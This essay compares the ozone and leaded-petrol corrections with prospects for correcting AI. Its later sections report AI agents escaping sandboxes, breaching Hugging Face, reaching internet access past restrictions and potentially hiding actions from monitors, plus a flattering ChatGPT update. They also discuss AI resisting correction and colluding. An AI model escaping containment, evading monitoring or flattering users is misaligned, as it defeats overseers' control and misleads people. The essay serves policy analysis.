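Countries adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while researchers were still flying aircraft through the Antarctic ozone hole to find out whether chlorine was causing it. The researchers announced their first results two weeks later. The diplomats therefore had a strong theory that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone and an alarming measurement of ozone loss over Antarctica, but not yet proof that chlorine had caused that loss.

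The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which wasn't enough to stop the gases from building up in the air. Suppose the air holds 1,000 units of a gas and 1% of it, or 10 units, breaks down each year. If people release 40 units a year, the stock grows by 30. If they halve releases to 20, it still grows by 10 a year. The stock shrinks only if releases fall by more than three-quarters. In 1990 governments agreed to stop production almost entirely by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

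The usual explanation for this success begins with the small number of producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it could expect to sell the replacements. But the replacements were partly a result of the rules they are supposed to explain. DuPont largely shelved its search for them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely again. It still didn't have good replacements ready in 1987.

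The United States also had a reason to act even if other countries did not. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting CFCs would cost the country $21 billion and that even acting alone would bring benefits of more than $1.3 trillion by 2075, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths. Such estimates depend heavily on the dollar value placed on a life, but a much lower value would still have justified the treaty.

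Trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Members agreed to stop buying CFCs, and later products containing them, from countries outside the treaty. Suppose a country saves $10 million a year by staying out and earns $40 million a year from exporting refrigerators. Once treaty members buy more than a quarter of those exports, the country does better to join, and its own market then closes to countries still outside. This is another case of Arthur's increasing returns, but here they favoured the correction, because each country that joined gave the rest more reason to follow.

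Developing countries also got money. Since the early 1990s a Multilateral Fund has paid for much of the cost of new equipment and training.

The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol expected to get details wrong, so the treaty requires a scientific review at least every four years. Members can then tighten the limits on any substance it already covers, and the new limits bind every member without further ratification. Adding a new substance takes longer because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

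They needed that procedure when their own remedy caused harm. *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) recounts that companies replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which also damage ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 members adopted the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that worldwide HFC production and use peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

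### The world without the treaty

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated what would have happened if ozone-depleting substances had never been regulated. They used a computer model of the atmosphere in which chemistry, temperature and winds affect one another, and assumed that these substances would increase by 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years.

In the simulation, the world loses 17% of its ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar ozone holes last all year, and summer levels of sunburn-causing radiation more than double in the northern mid-latitudes. In the tropics, ozone in the lower stratosphere stays roughly constant until about 2053, so people who measured it only there would have seen little cause for concern for decades. It then almost vanishes within five years, because the air has become cold enough for the reactions that caused the Antarctic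 hole.

This simulation is a poor forecast because it includes no government response. Governments would surely have done something as the damage spread, and some had already started, as the American spray-can ban shows. But CFCs last so long that after a ban in 2050, people would still have lived with a thin ozone layer for generations.

### A recovery that takes most of a century

Countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances that the Montreal Protocol controls, but the atmosphere is responding much more slowly. Levels of these substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their levels before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*.

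WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor the treaty's scientific assessments. The 2022 edition projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) says the full 2026 edition is due at the end of the year. In November 2026 NASA estimated a slightly later Antarctic recovery, in the 2070s.

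The size of the ozone hole in a single year provides little evidence of the long-term trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA attributes the 2026 hole's size to an unusually strong polar vortex. Newman estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels.

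The treaty also doesn't restrict feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, an exemption its drafters thought was harmless. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exemption was based on the assumption that only 0.5% of feedstocks would leak. Rising feedstock emissions, together with space debris, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Treaty members discussed feedstocks in November 2025 but postponed a decision, Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) reports.

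Scientists can find such problems only if someone keeps measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country had supposedly stopped making by 2010, had been rising since about 2012. Scientists used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The authorities there cracked down, and emissions fell again. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

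Funding is also falling. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) cites a campaign group's estimate that the Multilateral Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. Members agreed to provide $695 million, according to VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026). That is 28% less than the fund received for the previous three years.

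### Lead and the conference of 1925

Early car engines often "knocked", meaning some of the fuel ignited at the wrong moment and wasted power. In 1921 Midgley's team found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Alcohol worked too, but General Motors had little chance of patenting it. Drivers in Ohio could buy leaded petrol from February 1923, although doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous.

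In October 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill, some with hallucinations. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol. Ethyl, the company that General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales, and the US Public Health Service called a conference in Washington for 20 May 1925.

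An Ethyl executive told the conference that the additive was a "gift of God". Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. The two sides were talking about different dangers. The factory deaths came from large doses, which better ventilation could prevent, while Henderson worried about small doses that everyone would breathe for years.

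A committee of experts then had about seven months to investigate. It examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that wider and longer use might cause less obvious disease, and recommended that the government pay for further studies. Congress did not fund them, and sales resumed in 1926.

### How the question stayed open

For the next 40 years the lead industry paid for most of the research. Its leading scientist was Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, whose laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Kehoe said he would accept that the fuel was dangerous if anyone could demonstrate it. Few others had the money to look for harm, so the lack of evidence seemed to confirm that the fuel was safe.

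Kehoe also had to decide what counted as harm. He held that people were safe below about 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, because adults below that level rarely had obvious symptoms of poisoning. A standard based on obvious symptoms in adults could not detect whether lead had slightly slowed a child's learning.

Kehoe's comparison group was contaminated too. To find out how much lead in the body was natural, he tested Mexican villagers who lived far from traffic. He found lead in them and concluded that everyone carried some and could cope with it. But the villagers ate from dishes with lead glaze, so even accurate measurements would give a misleading answer. A study that compared smokers with people who live in smoky rooms would underestimate the effect of smoking in the same way.

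The evidence that refuted his argument came from Clair Patterson, a geologist at the California Institute of Technology. Patterson had calculated the age of the Earth from lead in meteorites, and had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory because outside lead kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as was natural, and that "typical" levels were therefore unsafe. He and his colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's snow had risen more than 200-fold since ancient times, most steeply after 1940. Patterson lost a Public Health Service research contract, and the National Research Council left him off its 1971 panel on airborne lead.

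Patterson had shown that people were contaminated with lead, but not that it harmed them. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman and colleagues published a study of schoolchildren near Boston who had no symptoms of lead poisoning. The researchers collected baby teeth, which store lead for years, because blood shows only recent exposure. The 58 children with the most lead scored about four and a half points lower on an IQ test than the 100 with the least, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as their mothers' intelligence. Two psychologists who had worked as expert witnesses for industry later accused Needleman of misconduct. Investigators criticised some of his procedures but cleared him, and many later studies found similar effects.

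NASA and other public bodies measured ozone with their own money, while nobody independent measured lead on a similar scale until the 1960s. DuPont could also do without CFCs, but lead was most of Ethyl's business. Opposition from industry can't be the whole difference between the two cases, because CFC makers disputed the science too. Neither can the number of producers or a lack of substitutes, since only a few companies made the lead additive and alcohol was available as a substitute from the start.

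### Ending leaded petrol

The first big reduction in leaded petrol in the United States owed much to new limits on other pollutants in car exhaust. To meet those limits, car makers fitted most new cars from 1975 with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed unleaded petrol. The Environmental Protection Agency separately ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol to protect public health. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court upheld the order by five votes to four, ruling that the agency could act on a significant risk without waiting for proof of harm.

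A national health survey happened to be taking blood samples while the United States was phasing lead out of petrol. Between 1976 and 1980, Americans' average blood lead fell by 37%, closely following the fall in leaded petrol sales. This result helped defeat a plan to relax the rules in 1982. The Environmental Protection Agency cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by about 90% in 1985 and 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

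Elsewhere the phase-out took another 25 years. In 2010 Innospec, a maker of the lead additive, pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for road vehicles, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### Counting the lost IQ points

Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. People born in the late 1960s lost an average of about six points.

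For people born since the mid-1970s, the researchers used blood samples from national surveys. No such surveys existed for older people, so the researchers estimated childhood blood lead from the amount of leaded petrol sold when each age group was young. They then used earlier studies to convert blood lead into lost IQ points, and multiplied by the number of people of each age.

The total of 824 million points is far less exact than it looks. The levels for older people are inferred, and the studies behind the conversion observed children without assigning them to different doses, so poverty may explain some of the gap. The blood samples also contain lead from paint, pipes and food cans, so petrol probably accounts for a large part of the total, but not all of it.

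An average loss of 2.6 IQ points matters because it can substantially increase the number of people with very low scores. If IQ scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people score below 70, a level that doctors associate with intellectual disability. Moving the whole curve down by 2.6 points raises that share to about 3.4%, an increase of roughly half.

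### Cause, stock and loss

Correcting either harm involved stopping the cause, waiting for what had already accumulated to decay, and accepting whatever losses remained.

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the cause | 22 years from the first warning in rich countries, 36 in developing ones | 71 years from the 1925 conference in the United States, 96 worldwide |
| Waiting for the stock to decay | Roughly 50 to 100 years for the main CFCs to fall to 37% of their peak | About a month for blood lead to halve, decades for lead in bone, centuries for lead in soil |
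| Losses that remain | Skin cancers and cataracts from the extra ultraviolet light | Lower intelligence and more heart disease among the people exposed |

The ozone layer can largely recover after CFC emissions stop because ozone forms naturally all the time, but recovery is slow because CFCs take a long time to break down. Lead leaves the blood quickly once exposure ends, but the damage it has done to a child's developing brain is permanent.

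Delay also does a different kind of harm in each case. An extra year of CFC production adds to the CFCs in the atmosphere and postpones recovery for everyone, but an extra year of leaded petrol harms another year's children for life, and a later ban can't undo it. About 3.5 million Americans were born each year in the late 1960s. At six IQ points each, the children born in a single year lost about 21 million points to lead from all sources.

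### PFAS

Governments have not yet stopped a third source of invisible harm, per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), which are thousands of synthetic chemicals found in products such as non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Many of them, or the substances they turn into, hardly break down, so even small annual releases accumulate in the environment. Researchers have linked some to kidney cancer and weaker responses to vaccines. An international treaty restricts a few of the best-studied ones, but companies have often replaced a banned chemical with a close relative. In 2023 five European countries proposed restricting almost the whole group, and the EU's chemicals agency aimed to finish assessing the proposal in 2026. The United States set drinking-water limits for six PFAS in 2024, then announced a year later that it intended to drop the limits for four. Delegates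 at a meeting covered by Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) heard that nearly a third of the gases controlled by the ozone treaty can be classified as PFAS. Some newer refrigerants break down into trifluoroacetic acid, which is very persistent, and the treaty's scientific panels are studying its effects. At the treaty's November 2026 meeting, campaigners listed PFAS pollution among the threats to its achievements. KBC's *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment* also reports that researchers have found PFAS in the water, sediment and plants of the Nairobi River.

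## Whether past corrections are a reason to expect the same with AI

Governments ended leaded petrol and nearly all CFC production, and they may eventually do the same with PFAS. Roads became safer, and a few cities took down motorways they regretted. People often infer from such examples that societies will correct AI too. The argument has three premises:

1. Societies have usually corrected harmful technologies.
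2. They did so before the loss became unrecoverable.
3. What made this possible also holds for advanced AI.

If all three are true, societies will probably correct AI in time.

### Which cases people remember

A list of famous corrections makes societies look better at correcting harm than they are, because it leaves out harms that nobody has noticed yet and harms that people know about but haven't stopped. Lead from petrol might have gone unnoticed for much longer if Clair Patterson hadn't needed a clean laboratory to date the Earth. Scientists have warned governments about fossil fuels for decades, yet carbon dioxide emissions from burning them reached a record in 2025.

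The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected the opposite kind of case in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013). For each case, the editors asked when the first credible scientific warning came and what regulators and others did or failed to do about it, according to the agency's *Twelve late lessons*. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos in 1898, and Britain banned the last type in 1999. The 2001 volume cites an estimate that the Netherlands would have saved about 34,000 lives if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. In its introduction to the second volume, the agency says that people often ignored clear evidence of hazards in the first volume's 14 cases.

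But in every case in the 2001 volume, there was an early warning and nobody took preventive action. So neither these cases nor a list of successes can show how often societies heed warnings. Together, they support only the claim that societies can correct a harmful technology and often take decades to do it.

Even a perfect record of past corrections would not prove that the risk of failure is low. Suppose societies had faced 20 dangerous technologies and corrected every one in time. If the chance of failure were 14% each time, the probability of 20 successes in a row would still be 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. The record would therefore be compatible with a failure rate that is alarming if a single failure could be permanent.

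The record also can't include a technology that wiped out humanity, because nobody would be left to record it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described this bias in 2010 and called it an "anthropic shadow". It doesn't apply to disasters that leave plenty of survivors, so the fact that no technology has yet left a whole society permanently unable to correct its mistakes is some evidence, though not much, that AI won't.

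### Corrections that came too late for some people

The second premise is false if it means that societies acted before anyone suffered a permanent loss. Children who breathed lead in the 1960s never regained the intelligence they lost, and the residents of Syracuse's 15th Ward never got their neighbourhood back.

The premise is more plausible if it means that societies kept the ability to correct course. Congress could still change the rules for new cars in 1966, and governments could still ban CFCs in 1987. But this was partly luck. The engineers who chose chlorine knew nothing about its effect on ozone, and bromine destroys ozone far more effectively, atom for atom. Paul Crutzen pointed out in his Nobel lecture that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season by the 1970s, before anyone was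 prepared for it.

The ozone case is weaker evidence of foresight than it appears. Institutions acted while the damage could still be corrected, but they had no influence on how long correction would remain possible.

### How often early warnings are wrong

Societies would have good reason to respond slowly if most early warnings turned out to be false. Critics of precaution often claim it leads governments to regulate dangers that don't exist. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 volume, Hansen and Tickner checked the examples these critics give.

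They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 alleged false alarms, most of them from a handful of publications. For each case they looked first at the conclusions of international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then at national reviews, and finally at journal articles. They used the definition proposed in *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). A case is a false alarm only if a government acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gives at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk wasn't there.

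| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Damage to the ozone layer |
| Scientists are still uncertain or disagree | 32 | Mobile phones |
| No government acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, an American decision to plant extra maize in case a blight returned, and regulators' reluctance to approve irradiated food.

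Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". That goes further than their evidence, because 32 cases are unresolved. If all of those risks turned out to be real, 4 of the 64 cases in the real, uncertain and false groups would be false alarms (6%). If none were real and governments had acted on all of them, 36 would be false alarms (56%). Their definition of a false alarm also excludes the scare over the MMR vaccine because no government restricted the vaccine, although fewer British parents had their children vaccinated. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Still, 28 of the examples critics chose to illustrate overreaction were real dangers.

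They also suggest that governments can catch excessive regulation quickly, but two of their four false alarms lasted a long time. American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate bacon in 1968 and didn't allow irradiated spices until 1983. Saccharin carried a warning label from 1977 until 2000.

The swine flu case shows how a reasonable early response can go wrong. In January 1976, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the deadly 1918 flu, and one of them died. Within about four months, Congress had paid for enough vaccine for the whole country. The epidemic never came, but some 40 million people got the vaccine before officials suspended the programme in December. They suspended it because a rare nerve disease had appeared in about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated, compared with fewer than one in a million of everyone else.

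One adviser had suggested producing the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. A few officials rejected the idea because distributing the doses would take too long. They may have been right about flu, but the distinction between preparing and acting is useful for AI. A government can practise shutting down a system, or pass a law that lets it do so, without shutting anything down yet, so little is lost if the warning proves false.

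Such preparation can still meet resistance. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* attributes this to businesses that expect short-term costs and scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Earlier corrections depended on people being able to see the harm. Anyone could count road deaths, and a scientist with the right instrument could measure ozone. AI has an advantage over cars here because software can keep a detailed record of what it does. OpenAI found the breach of Australia's Medicare system by searching old training runs. But the record belonged to the company, and the Australian officials responsible for the system had noticed nothing. A gradual loss of human influence might not appear in any log.

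People also had to trace the harm to its cause. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents in nine days, while the lead industry kept the dispute over leaded fuel going for 40 years. Tracing an attack would be harder if the agent ran on a stranger's computer, using a model that thousands of people had downloaded.

People correcting past harms also needed time. The United States started regulating car safety decades late and still saved many lives. With AI, people might have decades to act if disempowerment is gradual, but they might have very little time if a capable system escapes and copies itself. The agents at Hugging Face took less than 13 hours to get from one foothold to administrator-level access.

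Substitutes are often easier to find for AI than they were for CFCs. If a company withdraws a new model, its customers can usually go back to the old one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began withdrawing it within days. However, customers can turn to a rival's model, which may be no safer, and some become attached to the model they already use. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company soon restored it for paying customers.

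Open-weight models can't be corrected the way leaded petrol was. Cars stopped emitting lead once refiners stopped adding it, but downloaded copies of a model keep working after its developer withdraws it.

Past corrections also relied on people who didn't need the industry's permission. Patterson could measure lead in Greenland's snow without Ethyl's consent, though he lost a research contract because of it. METR's investigators could study the July attack only because OpenAI gave them access. They also relied partly on AI agents to analyse it, so they weren't fully independent of the technology they were investigating.

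Finally, earlier technologies did not themselves resist correction. A CFC molecule behaves the same way whether or not anyone is trying to ban it. The people who profited from these technologies did fight back, as when General Motors sent detectives after Ralph Nader, so people have overcome intelligent opposition before. But General Motors couldn't alter the government's accident statistics. A misaligned AI system might be able to interfere with the monitoring tools, records and off switches that people would use against it.

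OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and found ways to communicate across barriers. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. Because the agents were following instructions, the exercise is evidence of what they can do, but very little evidence of what they would do unprompted.

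The third premise is therefore fairly plausible for a hosted model whose failures people notice, but much less plausible for a copied model or for a system that hides its failures and resists correction. The historical record is more reassuring if one expects the first kind of failure.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI's harms to be mostly ones that people can manage. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies enormously but stayed under human control. They offer their view of AI as a normal technology as a description of AI today, a prediction for the foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it.

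Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is about speed. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Individuals and organisations then adopt those products and adapt to them, which usually takes longest. Factories needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because hospitals and banks have rules, liability and cautious managers. Slow adoption would give institutions time to learn.

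They apply the same reasoning to misalignment. A company won't let an AI system run anything important until it has done well at less important work. A system that took orders absurdly literally would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They argue that capability isn't the same as power, and that people can decide how much power to hand over. They regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative of the risks they consider.

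They recommend policies that build resilience, including better defences against hacking, protection for whistleblowers and rules for reporting incidents. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because a failure at one of them could then affect everyone.

They have since clarified the thesis and narrowed it somewhat. In September 2025 they wrote that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. Two months later they published a joint essay with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Both groups agreed that AI able to do essentially all the work people do at a computer would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI shouldn't currently control critical systems. Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), a notice for an event with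 Kapoor, still presents the original comparison with electricity and the internet.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor infer too much from slow adoption. AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but that doesn't show that AI is the same kind of technology as earlier inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that slow adoption gives people time to react either way.

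The attack on Hugging Face is a bigger problem for the view that AI is a normal technology, because OpenAI had never deployed the main model involved. Hospital rules and cautious bank managers can't slow down a system that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. Nobody decided to give the agents power over Hugging Face's servers, either. In that view's defence, the agents exploited familiar kinds of weakness, ordinary security work shut them out within days, and Hugging Face recovered.

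### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think AI will eventually produce a failure that nobody can correct. They argue this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Yudkowsky set out the central step of the argument earlier, in *AGI Ruin* (2022).

Engineers normally learn from failure. After an early bridge collapses, they build later ones stronger. As long as AI systems are too weak to overpower humanity, developers can also learn from failures, because people survive them and can switch the system off. But above some level of capability, a misaligned system could kill everyone or take permanent control. The first time developers run a system at that level is called the first critical try, because if their alignment methods fail then, they can't try again.

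Developers can test those methods on weaker systems beforehand, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the results will carry over. A weak system may behave well because it couldn't get away with misbehaving. A stronger one has options that its predecessors lacked and may know when it is being tested. They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. Unlike space engineers, AI developers grow their systems through training and know little about how those systems work inside.

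Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares partly about how AI systems would gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to grant it to systems that have earned it, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to take it. On their view, a good record in minor jobs would be no protection, because the system could have built that record as part of its plan to take power.

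Paul Christiano, who described how people might gradually lose control by pursuing measurable goals, replied to Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thought they could still learn something useful from earlier experiments and failures. How much they can learn this way seems to be the main point in dispute, and it could greatly affect their chance of success. Suppose a training method has five hidden flaws, each of which would be fatal in a powerful enough system, and developers can fix any flaw that shows up in weaker systems. If each flaw independently has a 50% chance of showing up, the chance of catching all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each has a 95% chance, the chance of catching all five rises to 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

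Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Today's models show deception and unauthorised action on a small scale, which suggests that at least some flaws appear early. But a flaw that appears only when a system could succeed in taking control would leave no such early evidence.

There may also be no single critical try. If many systems of similar ability monitor one another, one misaligned system might be unable to defeat both people and the other systems. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the systems might cooperate with each other instead of with people, and that even if AI approaches the dangerous level gradually, there is still a first time when failure is fatal. They want an international treaty to stop the development of more capable AI, enforced if necessary by military action against secret data centres.

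Besides the logic of a first try, their conclusion requires that developers will reach the dangerous level, that misalignment there is likely, and that a misaligned system would win. The historical record provides little evidence about any of these, because no earlier technology could form a plan to defeat the people trying to fix it. But the record can't refute their argument either, since they don't claim that societies are bad at correcting ordinary mistakes.

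### What a warning incident can teach

Narayanan and Kapoor think societies learn to manage a technology partly through incidents. They expect many incidents, mostly limited in scale, and expect companies and lawmakers to tighten their rules after the bad ones. The factory deaths of 1924, for example, led to better ventilation in lead plants. But the larger harm from small doses of lead continued for decades, which shows a danger of learning this way.

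Yudkowsky and Soares expect much less from warnings. A system that gets caught and stopped is weaker than the kind they fear, so repairing it may not solve the problem that matters. A system clever enough to escape control would also have good reason to avoid giving a warning.

The July attack is compatible with both accounts, so OpenAI's response is more informative. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company reduced the connections models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for functions such as logging and authentication. In September another model got out. OpenAI then had its own agents test the remaining services, and in almost every one they found weaknesses that gave them limited internet access. The company has now cut off internet access altogether while it trains its most advanced models.

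Each incident led to a stricter rule, which is a reason for optimism, but the July repair lasted about two months, and the agents trying to get out keep becoming more capable. A useful test would be whether the next incident is of a new kind. If developers prevent repeats and catch new problems sooner each time, they are learning quickly enough for now. Repeated escapes of the same kind would suggest that they aren't.

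### What institutions did in 2026

OpenAI restricted its own work several times. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. The September escape led to another pause, and training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. The company also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In its November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for its next stage.

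These steps were more than promises, because a company that delays a flagship product loses money and may lose customers. DuPont, by contrast, kept selling CFCs for more than a decade after the first warning. Still, OpenAI itself decided when to stop and when to start again, and the committees that review its decisions belong to OpenAI or the foundation that oversees it. A competitor under more financial pressure might choose differently.

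The White House accord of September 2026 covers more companies but commits them to less. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signatories agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have independent board committees review their compliance by the January date.

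Dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, though missing one carries no legal penalty. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, also asks who checks the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because an auditor that a company can choose, pay and dismiss has a reason to be lenient.

The United States and China also agreed in September to begin a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could save time in an emergency. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent's intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack. But shortly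 before the leaders met again in November, an investor quoted in the same article was still asking what would count as an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel.

After that meeting, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Each government would therefore find it hard to hold the other to its word. The members of the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, had written limits and could refuse to trade with countries that stayed outside. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) adds that new American restrictions on AI chips are straining relations between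 the US and China.

The EU and some American states have imposed enforceable duties on AI developers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that break the rules. Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so that clause wouldn't apply, although another clause, on models that deceive their developers, might. Illinois has made audits a legal duty for AI developers. Unlike a pledge, a legal duty isn't something a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient.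 However, an audit helps only if the auditor sees enough and somebody acts on the findings.

Congress has been slower to act. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants it to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, while President Trump says he opposes rules that would "control or stifle" the technology.

There are few measurements of what any of this has achieved. One encouraging sign is that OpenAI seems to be responding faster. In July it needed eight days to notice what its agents were doing. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that in September the escape happened on the 20th and the company began its pause the same day. That is a large improvement, but it is a single case, and the dates come from the company.

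Outside checks have been less reassuring. METR and Redwood Research said in October that an earlier pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes.

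When refiners took lead out of American petrol, a national health survey showed that the lead in people's blood was falling too. An equivalent for AI might be the number of unauthorised actions per million agent runs, with an outside body checking the count. Without such a figure, the public can see that companies have changed their procedures but can't tell how much safer their systems have become.
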